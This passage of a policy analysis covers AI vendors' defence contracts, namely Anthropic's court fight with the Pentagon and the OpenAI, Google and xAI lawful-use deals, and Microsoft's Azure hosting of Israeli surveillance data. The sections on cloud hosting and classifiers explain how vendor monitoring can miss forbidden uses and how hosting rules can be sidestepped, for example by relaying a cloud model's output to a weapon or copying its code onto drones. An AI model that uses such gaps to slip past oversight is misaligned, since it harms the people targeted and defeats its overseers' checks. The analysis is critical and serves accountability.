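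The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings conflict on motive, since the appeals court held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term and not for its views on AI policy. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court because he tied the threat to that term, but Michael's memo supports Lin because he counted the company's public statements as part of the risk. The government also argued in California that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract, which Lin took as a concession that accepting the term would not have protected the company.

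### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have read "manipulate" in the light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In that company, she argued, the word covers only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. It does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a widely available case summary, has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, which is the reverse of her position.)

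Her reading fits the list better, since reading "manipulate" to require no bad motive makes "maliciously" nearly redundant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority's best textual support is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, after writing "an adversary" in the older law.

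On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

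Lin's judgment has not fully settled the other case. The government had already appealed the preliminary injunction she issued in March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August judgment too. It is unclear whether the government has filed an appeal.

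### A veto, or a statement of fitness

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should make such decisions, not "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor supplies software the military depends on but reserves control over lawful uses of it.

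That uncertainty is real, though "veto" poorly describes the power Anthropic had. It could not stop Claude during an operation and would not have known the operation was happening. It could only complain to a partner after learning of a breach, or train the next model differently. The Pentagon could test that next model before accepting it, though tests may miss a rare refusal. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This concern applies to every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

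According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. This was the closest thing to a veto. The Pentagon had a good reason to reject the arrangement, since an officer facing an incoming attack would hardly have time for such a call. Still, the arrangement would have made a fixed prohibition more flexible, and an offer to discuss exceptions is weak evidence that a company plans sabotage.

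Anthropic counters that a seller knows its product's failures and may say what the product is unfit for. It describes its usage policy as covering "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where the claim is about reliability and better models could make it obsolete. A seller also has a reason to go beyond a warning, because the people an unreliable weapon kills by mistake are not party to the sale. That is one reply to a sceptic who says a warning would convey the same information and leave the decision to the buyer.

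The surveillance restriction fits the argument less well. Anthropic claimed that Claude might gather too much, but it worried more that AI would make mass surveillance practical while the laws governing it dated from before that was possible. A more capable Claude would increase this worry. The restriction is mostly a moral condition of sale, and it is more honest to defend it on moral grounds.

Sellers can set such conditions, and buyers who reject them can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the dispute sounded like a purchaser deciding that a product "isn't the right fit". Thayer's argument gives the Pentagon good grounds to stop buying Claude, but it does not by itself justify forbidding other companies to use Claude in their own work for the Pentagon.

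### Restrictions that pass through contractors

The two restrictions applied to the Pentagon through its suppliers. Anthropic's partners accepted the usage policy, and Michael himself referred to the terms of the company's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it depended on others to tell it about a breach. A vendor in this position has to ask questions like the one put to Palantir if it wants to know whether customers are following its rules.

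Michael listed that question among the reasons for the designation, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the dispute over the operation had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. If the ruling stands, it gives vendors a reason to ask integrators fewer questions and integrators a reason to avoid vendors who ask. A restriction could then remain in the contract without anyone checking whether the customer obeys it.

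The government can exert its power through contractors much more easily. Under the 2018 law, an agency can bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier for the agency's work. The label prevents the Pentagon's contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported in April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. Some contractors may go further than they must. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The technology trade association CCIA objected to the wider definition of risk and the uncertainty for contractors in its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

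Part of that uncertainty is about how distant Claude is from the final product. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance for cases in which "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded into their offerings". This is the problem of step (a) from the government's side. If a programmer used Claude to write the code that joins the databases, that code remains in the product even if the integrator switches to another coding assistant.

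The regulations under the older law partly answer this. They cover technology that a government contract requires the contractor to use, either outright or to a significant extent in providing a service or product. They exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. Under that test, the summariser at (b) would probably be covered and the programmer's assistant at (a) probably would not.

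The 2018 law required the Pentagon to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, though not to sort uses in this way. Tracing which contractors used Claude, and for what, might have been a less intrusive measure. The majority accepted "a clean break" instead, because of the delay and expense of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. The Pentagon pays those contractors and has far more power over them than Anthropic does. If tracing a general model through their products is too slow and expensive for the Pentagon, a vendor that cannot see any prompts is unlikely to be able to do it.

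## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day the government cut off Anthropic. Anthropic had insisted on two contractual bans that it had no technical means to enforce. OpenAI accepted a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" and said it would enforce its own limits mainly by running the model in the cloud, behind its safeguards. Its models have since replaced Claude in Maven, so they are now distant components in a working targeting system.

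### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published extracts from the contract on 28 February and added two sentences about surveillance on 2 March. Its red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems.

OpenAI relies on several protections. It provides the model to the Pentagon only through the cloud and doesn't allow edge deployment, where a model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which includes the classifiers, monitoring and refusal training used with a hosted model. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

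The commentator thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that defence contracts rarely give explicit permission for all lawful use. The Pentagon demanded this term from every AI supplier in its January memo. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argues that the law is only a minimum standard and that red lines work mainly as signals unless backed by enforceable technical and contractual safeguards.

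Most of the contract is still secret. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets, and the company did not respond to its requests for specific wording. The outlet then sued the government and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers from four AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. That section is probably the best source on what OpenAI can see.

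### The weapons clause

The contract is narrower than the red line. It bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a person's approval.

The main policy on the subject is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which sets a loose standard of "appropriate" human judgment. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, written by anonymous guests who had consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the government calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. The Pentagon interprets the directive and can rewrite it, so the contract clause only holds the Pentagon to its own policy. The clause adds no new limit,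 but it has some value because ignoring the policy would also breach the contract.

OpenAI explained its view of human judgment in its July 2026 principles for national security work. It thinks people can decide beforehand what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long, and need not decide on each action the system takes. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it need "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers should consider the system's role in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively.

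Those questions suit the sample pipeline better than the contract does. They would apply to the ranking at (d) even though an officer approves the target at (e), and OpenAI acknowledges in the principles that such an officer may defer to the software or lack the time to check it. OpenAI confirmed when it published the principles that they also cover its existing Pentagon work. But the company wrote the principles and can change them. It plans to build up precedents from individual decisions, as courts do, and promises to share them within the company, but it has not promised to publish them.

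### The surveillance clause

The first version of the agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", in line with existing law. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this wording did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers. American law mostly lets the government analyse such data freely, with the main exception of certain mobile phone location records. Staffing used to be the practical limit, since no agency had enough people to read a month of everyone's messages. Astral Codex Ten noted that a language model could read them all and score each citizen's presumed loyalty.

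Under the text added on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans at home. According to a second sentence, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This was a substantial improvement because it forbids something the law allows.

The new text begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that the ban goes no further than those laws. But that reading would leave the mention of purchased data with almost no effect, which is a good reason to reject it.

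The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. An agency that taps a cable for foreign communications also collects Americans' messages. It may keep these "incidentally" obtained messages and later search them for a particular person. An analyst who uses a model to search a million Americans' records for one foreign agent could plausibly deny deliberately monitoring the million.

OpenAI says the Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That keeps the model away from some of the most likely users of bulk data. The clause does not protect foreigners abroad. If the phone records at step (a) come from the country where the army is fighting, joining them does not break any surveillance rule in the contract.

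### Whether the contract fixes today's law

OpenAI says a change in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published extracts give this claim little support. They include a version date for only one document, the weapons directive of 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons systems. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. The surveillance statutes have years attached, such as 1947 and 1978, but those are part of their names. A court might well infer that drafters who dated one document expected the others to change.

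The guest writers add that the opening permission covers "all lawful purposes" without tying them to current law, and that later clauses do not automatically override it. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships has said the company meant the law in force at signing, and another executive has said much the same. The writers' legal expert considered this a highly unusual interpretation. OpenAI's position would be strongest if the Pentagon shared its intention or an unpublished clause confirmed it.

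If the Pentagon replaced its directive with one that required no human judgment for small drones, the model still could not direct them independently under OpenAI's reading of the contract, but under the critics' reading the restriction would disappear even though the contract's wording had not changed.

### What cloud hosting prevents

OpenAI also argues, independently of the legal wording, that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment and that a cloud-only model therefore cannot power them.

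This argument is persuasive for one kind of weapon, drones that find and attack targets on their own. Such a drone has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, and it may need to react faster than a large model in a distant data centre can answer. The software that controls its last few seconds of flight therefore usually has to be on board, and the Pentagon cannot load OpenAI's model onto the drone under this agreement.

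But a model in the cloud could steer a weapon over a link, as the guest writers objected, much as a human pilot flies a drone from another continent. Jamming would still be a problem, though many decisions need only one message. Suppose the army in the sample pipeline replaces the officer at (e) with a short program that sends the top entry on the model's list straight to the weapon at (f). The weapon needs the model's answer only once, before launch. The whole system now chooses and attacks targets without a person, even though the model has never left the cloud. Lawyers could argue over whether the model is "directing" the weapon and whether Pentagon policy requires a human at that point, but the hosting rule doesn't affect either question.

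Code is an even simpler route. A hosted model can draft guidance software, and an engineer can copy it onto a drone, where it runs with no connection to OpenAI. The database code at (a) and the plans at (c) can leave the cloud just as easily. Edge deployment concerns where the model runs, but most of what a distant component contributes is output that other people use elsewhere.

A vendor that hosts its model can update its filters or withdraw access after delivery, which it cannot do with a copy on someone else's machine. But Claude also reached the Pentagon through cloud providers, and Anthropic could neither read the prompts nor switch the model off. The vendor's control depends on who runs the servers and who may read the records. An earlier OpenAI product for federal agencies, ChatGPT Gov, can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to SiliconANGLE, so "cloud" need not mean OpenAI's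 own machines. The important difference from Anthropic's arrangement is that OpenAI says it operates the safeguards itself.

### What a classifier can learn from a request

A classifier is a program that checks requests or answers for signs of forbidden use. OpenAI says running and updating classifiers will help it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

In the sample pipeline, a classifier would detect little at (a), where the request is for code that joins phone records to vehicle registrations. An insurer's fraud team might want the same code. At (b), the input would be field reports, which are ordinary material on a military network. The purpose is obvious at (d), but the contract allows targeting with AI, so recognising a target list does not establish a breach. OpenAI would also need to know whether an officer reviews the list and whether policy requires that review,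 and the request is unlikely to include either fact.

Surveillance can be easier to spot. A request to reconstruct the movements of a named person in Ohio looks suspicious by itself, although the classifier cannot determine whether the analyst has a court order. Thousands of similar requests from one account would be much stronger evidence. To find that pattern, OpenAI would have to keep records from a classified network and let cleared staff study them, presumably with the Pentagon's consent.

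There is no public evidence that an OpenAI classifier is operating on the classified network or has flagged or blocked anything there, so outsiders have only the company's assurances. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept in September that the company's tools refuse uses that cross the red lines, and that the signed agreement includes those restrictions.

The July principles are more cautious than the February announcement. They list misuse classifiers among the tools that might supplement government oversight "where the risk warrants", and accept that OpenAI's visibility in very sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". They also describe OpenAI as "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". This description is hard to reconcile with independent verification, unless OpenAI means to catch only flagrant breaches and leave the rest to public watchdogs.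 OpenAI began an effort in August to give those watchdogs expertise and tools (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026), and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

### Who wins when a safeguard blocks a lawful request

The contract lets the Pentagon use the model for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI has full discretion over safeguards that might block some of those uses. The guest writers concluded that the red lines could hold only if OpenAI may block certain lawful uses. They wondered why, in that case, the company had not published the passage giving it this power.

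*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that the Pentagon, in one of the released papers, asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft that it rejected, and that the signed contract omits the phrase. The Pentagon also calls the paper a draft. However, The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. If OpenAI's account is correct, this is modest evidence that it could resist the Pentagon on this point.

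The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such resistance riskier, because the majority counted Claude's past refusals against Anthropic. That reasoning would apply more directly to OpenAI if its filters blocked a lawful operation, since OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, advertises that it can intervene while a model is in use.

Staff may give OpenAI a better view of how its models are used than software does. Under the February amendment, its engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American operations. An engineer working with a targeting team might know what the database code at (a) is for. But the engineer's job is to help the military use the system, and reporting a breach would mean reporting the people they work with. The expert whom the guest writers consulted doubted that OpenAI's people would have a meaningful role in sensitive work. Having staff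 there also makes OpenAI less distant, since a company whose employees help set up a targeting system cannot easily claim that it didn't know about it.

### Google's and SpaceX's agreements

Google and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's company xAI, have also agreed to lawful-use terms on classified networks.

| | OpenAI | Google | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
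| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Mass surveillance under the same "should not" wording | Not public |
| Control of safety filters | OpenAI | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Not public |
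| Basis of public knowledge | Published extracts, redacted papers | Press reports on the contract | Press reports on the deal |

xAI accepted first. A defence official confirmed its deal to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) on 23 February, while Anthropic was still negotiating. None of the papers that The Intercept obtained on xAI or Google contain an oversight section like OpenAI's. That proves little, because the outlet was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

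Google agreed to a deal with the Pentagon in late April. Its clause on autonomous weapons covers "including target selection", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which relays a report by The Information. That wording comes closer to step (d) than OpenAI's does. But the clause uses "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", and the officer at (e) would probably count as appropriate oversight. The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google's spokesperson named logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as areas where the company applies its expertise, but the contract permits far broader use.

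Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal with the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes a post in which he called the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His criticism is fair based on the reported wording, because a promise about what "should not" happen has little force when Google may not veto the use and must help loosen the filters on request.

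Google had been more cautious about a purpose-built weapon. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. It then supplied a general model for any lawful purpose, which could include writing software for somebody else's swarm. Reviewers can easily identify a project whose stated product is a weapon, but under a general licence they have no particular project to examine.

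In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks (South China Morning Post, *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX*). For OpenAI and SpaceX, the agreements completed earlier deals, according to To Vima. At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a portal that Anthropic had once discussed joining (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that avoiding dependence on one vendor is a priority. Using several vendors also weakens each one's safeguards, because an analyst whose request one model refuses may be able to try another.

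### Lawful use in civilian contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, considered a similar term for its own contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of GSA's standard AI clause, would have licensed the government to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the contractor is whichever company signs directly with the agency, which could be an integrator with another vendor's model in its product. If the vendor's usage policy forbade weapons work, the integrator would have been promising the government broader use than it had the right to grant. It would have had to negotiate an exception or leave the model out.

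GSA pulled back from that licence in its June redraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The redraft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.

GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that officials can apply to new contracts before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

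## Microsoft, Google and Israeli military surveillance

OpenAI expects to enforce its red lines partly by hosting its model itself. Microsoft was already in a similar position with the Israeli military. It sold its Azure cloud directly to the defence ministry, ran the servers and sent engineers to work with the customer. Yet Microsoft says it learned only from the press, in August 2025, that an intelligence unit might be using Azure to store the phone calls of millions of Palestinians. Storage, the main service at issue, is an even more ordinary contribution than the summaries at step (b) of the sample pipeline.

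### The calls on Azure

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, while Microsoft's Azure cloud let it keep the calls of millions. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* reports that the system started in 2022 and that officers could play back and analyse the calls.

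The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The outlets equate that with about 200 million hours of audio, but this figure converts the total. Unit 8200's share is unknown because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* (2025) reports that the military also checked conversations near possible targets. In the West Bank, the archive often served as a basis for arrests, and one officer said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to detain somebody, it found an excuse in the archive. Other sources insisted that the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.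 These sources are anonymous, and +972 Magazine does not connect any particular recording with a particular strike. The evidence about storage is stronger because it includes documents.

An archive of calls comes before step (a) in the sample pipeline, as raw material for the databases. Before a strike, somebody still has to find a call, understand it, connect it to a person or a building, and get approval. Some of Microsoft's other services may have been closer to the strike itself. SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* says the Associated Press found that the ministry had used Azure to translate communications and "fuel AI systems tied to airstrikes".

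How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. According to the leaked documents, engineers on both sides spoke daily. Unit 8200 told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. The unit apparently never stated the project's purpose outright, but an intelligence source thought that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily infer it, because the unit had run out of space for audio files.

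Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, a denial that Microsoft's own findings made hard to believe seven weeks later.

### Two reviews

On 15 May 2025, after months of press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that its first investigation had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The statement also confirmed that Microsoft sold cloud and AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) led with that confirmation.

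Microsoft also disclosed that it gave the Israeli government emergency support after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, meant to help rescue hostages. It approved some of the government's requests and refused others, so it was able to judge them individually, at least for that limited period.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | Result on 15 May 2025 | Start on 15 August 2025, first findings on 25 September |
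| Question | Did anyone use Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza? | Did a military unit use Azure to store calls from mass surveillance? |
| Investigators | Microsoft and an unnamed outside firm | Microsoft and the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants |
| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other business records |
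| Result | No evidence of harm or of a breach of terms | Evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report |

Microsoft admitted in May that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud supplied by other companies. These limits do not explain why the first review missed the calls, which were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres. Customer privacy does not fully explain it either, because the second review also did not access the ministry's files, yet it found evidence in business records, many of which Microsoft must already have had in May.

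Part of the explanation is probably that investigators were first looking for harm in Gaza, and someone doing that might see nothing wrong in a large storage bill from the Netherlands. By August, they had a named unit, a type of data and a location to check, and Microsoft acknowledged that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations".

The first review also relied on what employees were willing or able to say. Some engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200. Arab News relayed a Guardian report that Israeli staff may have concealed details of the work from senior management. Security clearances may have stopped others from speaking, and Microsoft has since promised clearer guidance on clearances outside the United States. Microsoft has not publicly explained why its first review found nothing.

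### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence about the Israeli Ministry of Defense's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI. Smith did not name the unit or list the services.

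The rule at issue, in Microsoft's standard terms of service, bans mass surveillance of civilians. Smith described the decision as a step to ensure compliance but did not declare a breach. Some press accounts, including SC Media's, went further and reported that the review had confirmed mass surveillance. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but has not disclosed the ministry's answer.

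Microsoft continued most of its work with the ministry. Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. In its closing report in 2026, Microsoft said it still provided the ministry with products and services including software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the company had "only disabled a small subset of services to only one unit". That is a fair description, but an end-use rule would allow another unit to keep using the same service to translate training manuals.

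The harder objection is that Microsoft had closely examined only one use. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. To do that, Microsoft would have needed to investigate the remaining contracts without waiting for another leak.

Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that Unit 8200 moved the surveillance data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. If so, the archive was gone weeks before Microsoft disabled anything, and the unit lost less than the announcement might suggest. Microsoft says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud.

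The unit might have managed without Microsoft even if no competitor had stepped in. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been considerably cheaper than using Azure. Other sources, quoted by Lawfare, said the unit turned to Microsoft because its own infrastructure could not "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls". Both accounts could be true if the unit had the money for servers but not the time or space to install them.

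### Checking use without reading customer data

The breach depended on whose calls Unit 8200 kept, how it had obtained them and how many there were. Nothing about the product itself revealed the breach. A broadcaster with a sound archive can buy the same storage, and courts and hospitals use the same kinds of transcription and translation. The unit's part of Azure had extra security, but Microsoft says it also offers specific protections to retailers and banks.

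Microsoft had to work this out indirectly because it never opened the ministry's files. Billing records can show how much a customer stores, where, how quickly the amount is growing and which AI services it pays for. Emails between engineers may show why the customer wanted the space. But these records could look much the same whether a unit holds recordings of a few thousand suspects under court orders or records everyone. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

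There are good reasons for those commitments. If a cloud provider opened a customer's files whenever somebody alleged misuse, law firms and newspapers could not safely store anything with it. In this case, Microsoft's investigators would also have had to listen to the private conversations of the people whose privacy they were trying to protect. However, the commitments cover the confidentiality of customers, not of the people on the recordings, who never agreed to the arrangement and may not know it exists.

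Microsoft's refusal to access the content was also partly policy. Smith wrote that the company does not access content "in this type of investigation", which does not rule out access in other types. Encryption can make access impossible if only the customer holds the keys, but Microsoft did not give that as its reason.

A promise to stay out of customer content also largely rules out classifiers like OpenAI's, but a vendor could do more without reading the files itself. Before signing a contract, it could ask a military customer to state in writing what kind of data it will store, about whom and under what legal authority. It could also require an independent auditor with a security clearance to inspect samples and report only whether the use complies. A ministry might lie or insist on a friendly auditor, but a false written answer would at least give the vendor clear grounds to end the contract.

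A vendor could also require the customer to prove compliance once the business records look suspicious. Microsoft did something close to this in September 2025 when it disabled the services on partial evidence and invited the ministry to respond. This may be the most workable approach for a general service such as storage, since only the customer knows what the data is. However, innocent customers may sometimes lose a service while they explain themselves.

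### The end of the inquiry and the new complaints

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026, as The National (2026) reported. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company wrote that Covington had finished its work and that the factual findings had not changed since September. It promised improvements in five areas:

- reviews before it signs contracts related to national security
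- its oversight of employees' security clearances in some foreign markets
- periodic checks of how its policies apply when a project or a conflict changes
- guidance for employees on acceptable use
- ways for employees to report concerns, including anonymously

The reporting channel addresses the most obvious failure, which is that people in Israel apparently understood the project better than headquarters did. Periodic checks might help too, because the unit's leaders hoped to increase its data "tenfold" and Microsoft could have asked why in a yearly review. But Microsoft did not commit to having anyone inspect the data, even an outside auditor, so a customer could still pass the checks by giving a plausible false account.

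The Decoder noted that the closing report does not mention the staff departures at Microsoft Israel. Microsoft had reportedly fired the head of its Israeli business, and the digital rights group EFF objected that the public should not have to guess whether this was connected to the investigation. In a letter on 7 May, EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish the full findings. In August, Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade, as general manager of Microsoft Israel (Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026)).

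Critics have also filed complaints under European data protection law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's regulator that Microsoft's processing of the intercepted calls had "facilitated war crimes", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch regulator to act over a separate system, the Al Munasseq app, which Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits.

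Permit holders must send a selfie with GPS switched on to confirm their return to the West Bank, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), which relays reporting by the Anadolu news agency. Human rights groups obtained internal records from a Microsoft whistleblower. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that Amnesty's Security Lab examined the records and found that Microsoft's Dutch servers consistently handle functions ranging from surveillance to authentication. The groups also warn that the Israeli app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they do not claim to have shown that it happens.

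Microsoft said it takes the allegations seriously and will respond to the regulator. It also said that it does not monitor customers' workloads, for data protection reasons, and that all customers must follow its terms of use. Its position was much the same in 2025, when the evidence also came from a leak. A regulator might achieve more than Microsoft's own reviews did, because European law lets it demand information and order a company to stop processing personal data, regardless of what the company has promised its customers.

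### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could at least disable the services once it had evidence, but Google and Amazon may have given up that power in Project Nimbus, their contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported, based on leaked documents, that the contract forbids both companies from suspending Israel's access or restricting how it uses their services, even if the use breaks their ordinary terms.

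Google has said that Nimbus is for government ministries that use its commercial cloud and agree to follow its terms, and that the work is not aimed at classified or military tasks related to weapons or intelligence. The October report also described a secret signal the companies would use to alert Israel when they gave its data to foreign authorities. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

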